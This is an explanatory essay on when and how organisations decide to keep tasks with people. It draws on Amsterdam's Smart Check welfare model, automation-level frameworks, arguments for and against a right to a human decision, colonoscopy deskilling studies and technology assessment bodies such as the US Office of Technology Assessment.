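# Deciding not to automate a task with AI: procedures, stability under competition, and verification

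## What does it mean to decline to automate a task?

Declining to automate a task means deciding that people will keep doing work an AI system could do, either all of it or only the step where someone makes the choice. Governments, companies and professional bodies face such decisions over tasks as different as firing a weapon, sentencing an offender and approving a loan. The ideas behind these decisions come from technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects before a society commits to it, and from arms control, where states have argued over how far a machine may select and attack a target on its own. They also come from public administration, which deals with who may make decisions about a citizen, on what grounds, and what record must be kept.

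Amsterdam's welfare office offers a small-scale example of the choice whether to automate a task. Caseworkers chose which applications to examine more closely before paying benefits, until the city piloted a model called Smart Check from April to July 2023. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation meaning roughly "worth investigating") describes the workflow. The model used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second employee investigated, and a third, in another department, decided on the benefit. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city later scrapped the model because some biases persisted in live use.

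An office in this position has four options, and two scales from research papers divide them in almost the same way. The first is from *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), which presents a decision protocol written at the research laboratory of the bank Santander. The second is from *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), which uses it in a survey of what people want to delegate.

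| Outcome | In the benefit office | Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | Lubars and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts alone | The model picks applications and investigations open without anyone looking at the picks | automate | AI only |
| The machine acts under supervision | The model picks, investigations open, and a supervisor can stop them | hybrid | human in the loop |
| The machine advises and a person decides | The model labels applications and a caseworker picks | augment | machine in the loop |
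| People do the task without it | A caseworker reads the files and picks | preserve | human only |

Lubars and Tan use "human in the loop" for work that the AI leads, with a person giving suggestions or confirmation where appropriate. A stricter usage applies the phrase only when a person must act before the system's output takes effect.

That stricter usage also gives a practical way to tell a refusal from a supervised automation: ask what happens if the person does nothing. When the machine acts under supervision and the supervisor has gone to lunch, the investigations open anyway. When the machine only advises, an absent caseworker means that no investigation opens. So an office declines to automate if its people work without the model, and it also declines, at the deciding step, if the model advises and a caseworker really decides. (A caseworker who approves every label unread has kept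 the decision on paper only.)

Surveys suggest that people like the advisory arrangement best. Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers about 100 tasks, collected about 1,000 responses, and found no task for which the average preference was full automation. The preference seems to have persisted as systems became much more capable. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted 1,535 responses from software developers on a five-level scale, and most accepted AI-produced work but kept the decisions for themselves. For design and human-facing work, the median developer wanted only suggestions. These are preferences, though, and the developers were speaking about their own jobs. Respondents in the 2019 survey also agreed very little about any given task, so an office could not rely on public opinion to decide how to handle benefit claims.

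### Why the unit is the task

A decision not to automate should be about a specific task, whereas public argument about automation usually concerns whole jobs, such as whether AI will replace caseworkers. A caseworker does many different tasks, including interviewing applicants, writing letters, correcting records and explaining rulings to people who are upset about them.

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate what share of each task's content current AI could perform. Differences among tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in those scores. Profession and grade together, the nearest equivalent to an ordinary job classification, explained 4.0%. Across 2,818 economist vacancies, the average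 score was 0.39, while the standard task lists for the occupation, which treat every economist alike, gave 0.53 and 0.61. A ministry that decided not to automate any economist's job would protect many tasks that nobody cares to protect, and it might still miss the one that matters. The International Labour Organization reached a compatible conclusion from nearly 30,000 job descriptions, finding that few jobs consisted entirely of tasks that AI could fully automate at the time (UN News, 2025).

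The scores will change over time. When Ledingham and colleagues had older versions of two models rescore a sample, the averages were about 0.1 lower than with the newer versions. They also insist that a high score does not indicate adoption, since law, accountability, procurement and managers' choices also affect what an organisation lets a machine do. Declining to automate a task is a decision about what AI is permitted to do, which some companies' rules now separate from what it is capable of doing. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework from a large enterprise, grades AI agents on five levels of capability and treats the autonomy they may exercise as a separate question.

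Even the task can be too coarse a unit, because labeling it "human" or "AI" can hide how the two shared the decisions within it. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people working with AI reported who had proposed each option in their work and who had selected it. For decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern was for the AI to propose and a human to select (55.4%), and humans made the final choice in 85.5%.

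### From lists of strengths to stages and levels

The first well-known attempt to divide work between people and machines did use whole functions. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control with a list of what each side did better, which engineers later nicknamed MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce it. Abridged, it reads:

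| People surpass the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
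| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side performs it better. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many of their readers. They warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and they named cost, training and the upkeep of skills as further considerations. Sidney Dekker and David Woods later rejected the assumption that people and computers have fixed strengths that a designer can substitute for one another, because a new machine changes the work around it and creates new human weaknesses.

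De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what engineers in fact automate. They argue that engineers generally automate a task when the machine outperforms the person, and that automating it makes no sense otherwise. They may well be right, but under this rule a task stays with people only while the machine is worse at it. Computers surpassed people at storing large amounts of information long ago, and few would now assume that people will stay better at pattern recognition or inductive reasoning. Amsterdam stated in its register entry that Smart Check judged which applications deserved investigation better than its staff did. Taken literally, the rule implies that the city should use the model, so a city that still wants a caseworker to choose needs a criterion other than performance.

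It also needs a finer description of the work, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the one that most later writers use. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the choosing stage they used a ten-level scale:

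- At level 1 the computer gives no help.
- At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
- From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person learns afterwards. At level 10 the person has no part in the matter.

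The question about the absent caseworker separates levels 1 to 5, where nothing happens unless a person acts, from level 6 and above, where the system goes ahead if no one responds.

In the Amsterdam workflow, software collected data on address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, and the model analysed them. People carried out the investigations and decided on the benefit. The first two stages of the task were therefore automated, and the last was human. The stage of choosing whom to investigate is harder to classify because it had two branches. A flagged application was investigated only if an employee agreed, which is about level 5. An unflagged application went on to ordinary processing, where staff could still refer it for investigation. If nobody did, the model's label stood, which is closer to level 6. According to the register entry, no automated decision-making took place.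 That is correct for the award of the benefit, but for the choice of whom to investigate, it holds more firmly for the people the model flagged than for those it did not.

### The parts of a decision procedure

If the office wants its decision to depend on more than one manager's mood, it needs a procedure that someone else could repeat. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) divides impact assessments into components such as the event that triggers one, the assessors, the time frame, public access and redress. A procedure that can end in a decision not to automate needs a similar set of components.

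The decision starts with a trigger, an event that obliges the office to ask the question, such as a purchase request for a fraud model. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues place their protocol before the organisation commits to deployment, because the existing frameworks they compare it with apply only once a candidate system exists. The decider must have the authority to say no, and in a welfare office might be the director, the city council or a court. The usual criteria are accuracy and cost, but a refusal may rest on others, such as fairness to applicants or meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that a person who understands the system be able to answer for what it does.

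The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it often affects the decision more than the criteria do. Under the Santander protocol, whoever proposes automation must first show a net benefit of at least 15%. The burden then shifts to the other side, because automation goes ahead unless a risk score reaches a set threshold. Another office could keep the burden on the proposer and allow a model only after its sponsors had shown that it harms no group of applicants. The two offices could reach opposite decisions about the same model on the same facts.

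The remaining parts apply after the verdict. The first is a record of the grounds, so that a successor or an auditor can test them. The second is a reopening condition, a date or event that brings the question back. The Santander protocol requires a documented rationale and a yearly review for every task that it leaves with people. The third is enforcement, in case somebody automates the task anyway. Without it, the director may refuse the fraud model in March and find in June that caseworkers have been pasting application files into a chatbot. Offices tend to forget enforcement because a refusal looks like a decision to do nothing, which does not seem to need policing.

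### Refused in principle, refused for now, or never considered

There are different reasons why a caseworker, rather than a model, might choose which files to investigate. The office may have refused to automate the choice in principle, holding that a person should decide whom the state investigates however good the model becomes. It may have refused for now, because the model is still biased or the staff cannot yet check it. Or it may not have refused at all, because nobody raised the question or because someone calculated that automation would cost more than it saved.

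If the machine improved until it made no more mistakes than the best caseworker and treated every group alike, a refusal for now would lose its grounds, but a refusal in principle would not. People mix the two freely when they explain themselves, so researchers have to separate them. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), a study of how people divide tasks between humans and AI, codes participants' reasons for not wanting an AI's help with that division. One code covers distrust of the AI's accuracy, another the wish to own the decision, and a third the view that such decisions need human judgment. The third code mixes both kinds of refusal. It includes the belief that people should make decisions about people, which no improvement in AI can refute, and the belief that an AI would neglect the employee's wellbeing, which a better system might well refute.

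Procedures can also obscure the distinction. The Santander protocol returns "preserve" both when automation would destroy knowledge that only experienced workers hold and when it would save less than 15%. The second result is a financial calculation that a cheaper model could reverse. The protocol handles temporary refusals more carefully. It projects each risk score up to five years ahead, and if a task fails today on a risk that should shrink, it sets a date when someone must decide again. If the risk to resilience falls by the default 0.02 a year, a task that scores 0.75 against a limit of 0.70 drops to 0.69 after three years and is reviewed then. The default rate is the expert judgment of one laboratory.

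If nobody has considered automating a task, there is no date on which anyone decided against it. From outside, an office that rejected a model after long argument looks the same as one that never thought of buying one, because caseworkers read the files in both. The difference matters when a vendor halves its price, because the first office has reasons on record that the vendor must answer, while the second can sign the contract without anyone noticing that there was a decision to make.

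## What reasons are there for keeping a task with people, and what does it cost?

An office that records its reasons for refusing to automate a task will have to defend them when the vendor returns with a better model. Higher accuracy can invalidate reasons for refusing temporarily, but not reasons for refusing in principle. Philosophers and lawyers have offered both kinds, and several of the best-known arguments combine them.

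### Error, bias and opacity

The usual argument for keeping a decision with people is that the state owes its citizens accurate, fair and explainable decisions, while AI systems make mistakes, treat some groups worse than others and often cannot explain their results. This argument works only if people do better on all three counts, a premise its supporters often leave unstated.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) disputed that premise. Huq asked whether someone facing a government decision on bail or benefits has a right to have a human make it. For tasks that both people and machine-learning tools can perform, Huq found that the tools often wrongly flag fewer people and miss fewer cases. A tool's errors may still fall more heavily on one race, but judges' errors can be just as unequally distributed. Judges' reasoning is also opaque, because nobody can observe it directly.

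Defenders of human decisions can argue that a flawed model repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it, while caseworkers make different mistakes, which a colleague may catch. This is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before using it, but it justifies refusing the model only until someone fixes the flaw. Huq therefore proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which means at a minimum that the tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's ordinary standards of performance.

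Huq wanted to keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, because the machine learning of 2020 could do little more than predict outcomes from past data. Huq expected that limit to hold for the foreseeable future. That expectation was soon outdated, since current language models can produce long arguments for either side of an ethical question, whether or not anyone should act on them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes how dramatically the technology has changed since Huq wrote. An office that adopts Huq's exclusion should treat it as temporary and set a date to review it.

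### Predicting what a person will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan made a narrower case against systems that predict an individual's future and use the prediction to decide how to treat that person, such as a reoffending risk score used to decide who stays in jail. They list seven recurring flaws that undercut the claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency developers use to justify these systems. For instance, the data usually record something other than what the decision-maker cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. An accurate prediction also does not show which intervention would help, and the person concerned can rarely contest it. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate unless its developers can show that they have overcome the flaws.

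Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and calls on states to prohibit the risk profiling of individuals in law enforcement, migration and social security. Amnesty argues that better data would not fix the practice, because an authority's decision to predict welfare fraud already reflects its priorities. Even if every record is correct, the system will concentrate on the people the authority has historically watched most closely. Amnesty's definition of risk profiling covers both fully and partly automated scoring, so it would include a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check.

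An office with 50 investigators and 5,000 applications still has to choose which ones to investigate. If it drops the model, its caseworkers will guess who looks suspicious, and their guesses are also predictions, made without a record that anyone can examine. Amnesty responds by distinguishing profiling from factual indicators about an individual. An office can investigate an applicant because their declared income differs from their tax records, which doesn't require predicting what similar people tend to do.

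That is a good answer, but it changes what the argument supports. The argument becomes an objection to prediction by people as well as by models, so it applies equally to a caseworker who picks files by hunch. An office that accepts it should stop sorting applicants by suspicion altogether, rather than hand the sorting back to staff.

Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) comes closer to a reason for keeping people in particular. It starts from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits. A statistical model generalises from earlier cases using features that somebody chose in advance, so it cannot respond to a relevant circumstance that nobody thought to include. For example, an applicant's address history may look erratic because she has been moving between friends' flats to get away from a violent partner. The model's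 data may not record this, but a caseworker who reads her letter will understand it.

Critics reply that people generalise too. A caseworker with 20 years' experience sorts letters into types, and Huq says it is probably a mistake to assume that humans always have individual evidence while machines have only statistics. Binns can accept this and still insist that a person can recognise a new consideration as relevant, even if many people often fail to. That distinguishes people from the scoring models Binns had in mind, but the difference has narrowed because a language model can also read the letter. An office can test whether the model gives the right weight to the violent partner, so much of this argument could stop applying if models do well enough.

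### Reasons that a better machine does not remove

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the classic argument that some tasks should not be given to a computer even if it could do them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was dismayed when some psychiatrists proposed developing such programs to treat patients. He argued that therapy and judging legal cases require wisdom, respect and understanding between people, which people acquire by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and the knowledge that they will die. A computer has not lived such a life, so however good its output, it does not offer a patient what a therapist does.

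Patients may see it differently. Huq mentions Woebot, a free therapy chatbot that one to two million people were using by 2018. Users found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. It is hard to tell someone who feels better after using it that they should have waited for human understanding they could not afford. A defender of Weizenbaum could reply that relief from symptoms is not the same as being understood, and that a health service with a cheap chatbot may stop paying for therapists. His argument seems to hold in a narrower form, for tasks in which the relationship is part of what people want from the service, such as sitting with a dying patient or conducting a funeral. It gives little reason to keep people picking benefit files, because the applicant never meets the person who picks.

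Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their case for keeping human judgment in courts on equality. They concede that the argument from machine error "will wear thin as technology evolves". They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that the parties could in principle change places. A machine will never stand trial, as jurors know they might, so it should not sit in judgment, however accurate it becomes. They accept the odd consequence that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

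A reply came from Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that human judges must be liable to judgment, but treats this as a means to further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve some other way. For example, if the point is to stop judges from treating defendants carelessly, a machine that takes care for other reasons would serve just as well. (Ebrahimi Afrouzi is no enthusiast for AI judges, and offered a separate argument against them in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).)

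Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that judges who could themselves be defendants are able to show mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Whether this is right depends largely on what mercy means. A machine could give a lighter sentence in a deserving case, but only a person can show mercy if it means that someone who might have been in the defendant's place chooses to hold back. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could then ask what the defendant gains from this second kind of mercy, given that the sentence is the same. People who think the defendant gains something will want a human judge however well machines perform, and an experiment is unlikely to settle their disagreement with people who think the defendant gains nothing.

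Role-reversibility also applies outside the courtroom. A caseworker who opens an investigation could lose the job next year and apply for the same benefit. Role-reversibility is less reassuring when the people who decide are very unlikely to change places with the people they decide about, as is true of many judges.

### A right to a human decision

According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of human review for important automated decisions. The usual justification, which does not rest on accuracy, is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, even when doing so does not change the result. Nobody can take part in a calculation, the argument goes, so a person should decide.

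Huq doubts that the first premise holds as strongly as the argument needs. American criminal law, where participation seems to matter most, mainly protects defendants' choice of a lawyer, who then speaks for them. Huq also considers broader effects. Requiring a person to decide slows the state down, because each use of power takes somebody's time, and Huq accepts that this could justify keeping a person in charge of lethal drones. Human discretion also leaves room for the law to develop. But Huq denies that such benefits establish an individual right, since individuals under pressure from the state are poor guardians of a public interest and may not invoke the right at all.

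This criticism is weaker against a decision not to automate, because Huq is criticizing a right that each citizen could claim in court. A ministry can decide that its officials will continue to rule on asylum claims without anyone holding such a right. Huq allows that human decisions can be a useful tool of institutional design, provided they work better than alternatives such as regular audits. The ministry therefore has to name the public benefit it expects from human decisions and explain why audits would not provide it.

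### Responsibility

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control. If such a machine does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that waging war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. The programmers did not choose the target, the commanding officer could not predict the choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He concluded that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets.

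Societies often close such gaps in responsibility by making someone else liable. Employers pay for harm that their employees cause without warning, and a minister could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a welfare model does. This secures compensation, and perhaps a resignation, but it does not give the injured person somebody who made the choice and can explain it. Whether that matters enough to forbid automation probably depends on the task. Most people want their money back after a wrong parking fine. But many families would be insulted by a payment for a wrongful killing, or the wrongful removal of a child, from a department that cannot say why it happened.

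This reason holds even if the model is more accurate than a person. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes harms fewer people, but each of them still has no one to question. Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person really decides. If a caseworker approved a label without reading it, an applicant who appeals will learn the caseworker's name but not the reasons for the decision.

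### Keeping human skill alive

Another argument for keeping a task with people is that they lose a skill if they stop practising it. Machines sometimes fail or go offline, and then only a skilled person can step in or even notice the mistake, so people should keep enough of the work to stay in practice. Researchers have recently begun to test whether people lose skills when they use AI.

Short experiments have found that learners who use AI can do worse once it is taken away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analyzed 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those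 who had worked alone. Participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews comparable trials, including one in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided scores, while a tutor that guided them largely avoided the harm.

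These results concern people who were still learning or who used a chatbot for about 15 minutes. An organisation deciding whether to automate its experts' tasks needs evidence from experts at work, and the best-known study of this kind is of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

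Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done on AI-free days in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out all of these examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

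A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues list many of the difficulties themselves:

- The patients in the two periods were not the same. Those in the second were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it.
- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres went from 795 diagnostic examinations to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that this heavier workload might explain the result.
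- The records did not include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.
- The centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, as one would expect if their earlier figures had been partly luck.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism and adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The paper also reports that doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. Either they had lost more skill than the tool could make up for, or something else lowered their detection rates both with and without it.

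A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
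| Second set of unaided examinations | On AI-free days, while the doctors were using AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors, before and after | None took part | 31.9% and 36.3% |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. The trial also has weaknesses, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and learners improve with time anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both main results could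 be right if the loss is temporary, appearing while doctors rely on the tool and fading once they stop using it.

If AI does erode doctors' skill, a hospital may not be able to prevent this by switching the AI off on some days. The Polish centres did this for nearly half of their examinations, and the fall occurred on those days. At present, the evidence that AI erodes expert skill is one disputed study, and a better designed trial is evidence against it. An organisation that declines to automate for this reason should describe its decision as a precaution.

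The precaution can also harm patients if the tool would have found something that the doctor missed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, but the experienced ones gained nothing. Senior doctors might therefore practise unaided with little harm to patients, while juniors, who most need the practice, would miss the most.

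As tools become more reliable, people less often need a doctor who can work without them, but it also becomes more likely that no doctor still can when a tool fails. Greater reliability therefore weakens this reason for keeping the task with people, but doesn't remove it unless the organisation is sure it will always have the tool.

### How much of the public's objection is about performance

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how many objections to automation would remain if the technology improved. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), they asked Americans about 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. The 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation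 lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. For about 28% of occupations, then, people objected to AI's performance and dropped the objection when they imagined a better, cheaper AI.

Friis and Riley found that respondents held 12% of occupations off-limits on principle because they considered automating them morally repugnant. These include caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, which is close to the list that Weizenbaum's argument would give. By subtraction, there are roughly another 30% of occupations that respondents did not find repugnant to automate but still would not accept automating, even with a superior and cheaper AI. They may have worried about jobs, or may have doubted that the AI would be as good and cheap as described.

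These figures measure public feeling and need careful interpretation. The abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 people per occupation. The survey also asked about whole occupations, so a respondent who wants a human therapist may not mind software that books the appointments. Between 94% and 96% of respondents approved of AI as a tool that supports human work. Repugnance also does not prove that a reason for keeping a task with people is sound. Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public wants to shield from AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately white and female workers, and none of the arguments for human judgment would justify that pattern.

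### What refusal costs

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that recent legislation insists more strongly on human involvement as the stakes of a decision rise. Lobel sees significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If Lobel is right about the evidence, requiring a human does the most damage in the decisions where mistakes are most serious.

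*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, did most to establish this worry. The researchers used the records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would not come back to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

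Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they see similar cases. They had the model choose additional people to jail from among the defendants lenient judges had released, until the total jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's using only people whose behaviour was on record. In their simulations, using the model's rankings would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. Huq cites a similar result for domestic-violence cases, where a model could have reduced the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%.

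These were simulations, and they scored judges on a single outcome. A judge who released a risky defendant may have been considering the children at home. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the general argument that human decisions are so poor that a machine must be an improvement. They hold that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations that such comparisons leave out. Those considerations may explain some releases of risky defendants, but they cannot explain all of the gap, because compassion is seldom a reason to jail a low-risk defendant while releasing a high-risk one.

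Driving is a cleaner comparison, because few people think a taxi driver needs to show mercy. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Separately, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. They counted 9 claims for property damage and 2 for bodily injury, where human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26.

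Waymo contributed to both comparisons, and at the time its cars drove mostly on city streets in good weather. The distance was also too short to draw much of a conclusion about deaths. American drivers kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over 56.7 million miles. But the difference in injuries is far too large for these limitations to explain away. Keeping driverless taxis out of a city to protect drivers' jobs may be defensible, but some pedestrians will be injured as a result.

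Refusing to automate a task can seem to have few drawbacks partly because of the comparison people choose. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. The story is a fair warning about the software, but it compares a software failure with unusually good work by a person, and an applicant cannot count on getting that official. The actual alternative to a model is the office's existing staff, with their backlog, their habits, and the differences in how they handle cases.

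Choosing people over a machine without weighing how well each does the task can lead to worse results, as it did in Flint, Michigan. The city had been using a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it dropped the tool and went back to having people choose where to dig, which Huq reports had a far lower hit rate. Residents had reason to be distrustful after officials had failed them over their water for years. But crews dug up sound pipes, while defective ones stayed in the ground and people kept drinking water from those.

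The machine, too, should be judged by how it performs in live use. Amsterdam's carefully designed model still showed biases there, so a vendor's test results are no better a guide than an idealised caseworker. Before an office declines to automate, it needs to know how often its own staff investigate people who did nothing wrong, how often they miss real fraud, and whether the mistakes fall evenly across groups. Few offices have ever measured this, because nobody asks for caseworkers' error rates until automation is being considered. An office whose reasons are all about performance can compare these figures with the machine's to see which process does better. An office that refuses on principle can see how many extra mistakes refusing would cause, and decide whether it is willing to defend that number to the people affected.

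## What does technology assessment offer for deciding before the effects are known?

An office deciding whether to automate can measure its caseworkers' mistakes, but it can't measure a model's mistakes in live use until it has deployed the model. By then it may have signed a long contract and moved the caseworkers elsewhere. Technology assessment tries to address this problem by studying the likely effects of new technologies in advance. Governments set up bodies to do this from the 1970s, and algorithmic impact assessments later applied the idea to single systems.

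### Bodies that advise

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to warn its members early about what new technologies might do. The OTA could tell Congress that a technology did not work, but it had no power to stop anyone from using it.

The OTA's study of the polygraph shows how much such advice can achieve. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the readings to judge whether they are lying. In 1983 the Reagan administration planned to use polygraphs to screen many more federal employees and to penalise those who refused. The House Government Operations Committee had concluded in 1965, and again in 1976, that science did not support the polygraph's validity, and it asked the OTA to review the evidence. The OTA published its review as *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). According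 to the abstract from NCJRS (1983), the US Justice Department's reference service, the OTA found some evidence for using polygraphs to investigate a specific crime, but concluded that the research did not support using them to screen staff.

That was close to a "no" for one use of a machine. But the Office of Technology Assessment had kept to scientific validity, as the committee had asked, and did not consider privacy or ethics. Its objection would therefore have lapsed if someone had built a polygraph that worked. Nor did federal agencies have to follow it. In 2007, the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that the Energy Department was still screening employees by polygraph, although a new standard would significantly reduce the number tested. (In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff, but it exempted the government.)

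Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, suggests that the OTA's neutrality made it hard to defend, because budget-cutters could argue that Congress already had a research service that supplied neutral information. Some of the work later moved to the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 (Sargent, 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*).

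The Danish Board of Technology asked lay people to assess technologies at "consensus conferences", which Richard Sclove describes in an essay for the Context Institute. The Board advertised for volunteers and picked about 15 who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the subject. The panel spent a weekend working out its questions, and the Board then found experts with widely differing views to answer them. After a three-day public hearing, the panel announced its conclusions. The process took about six months, compared with about two years for a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

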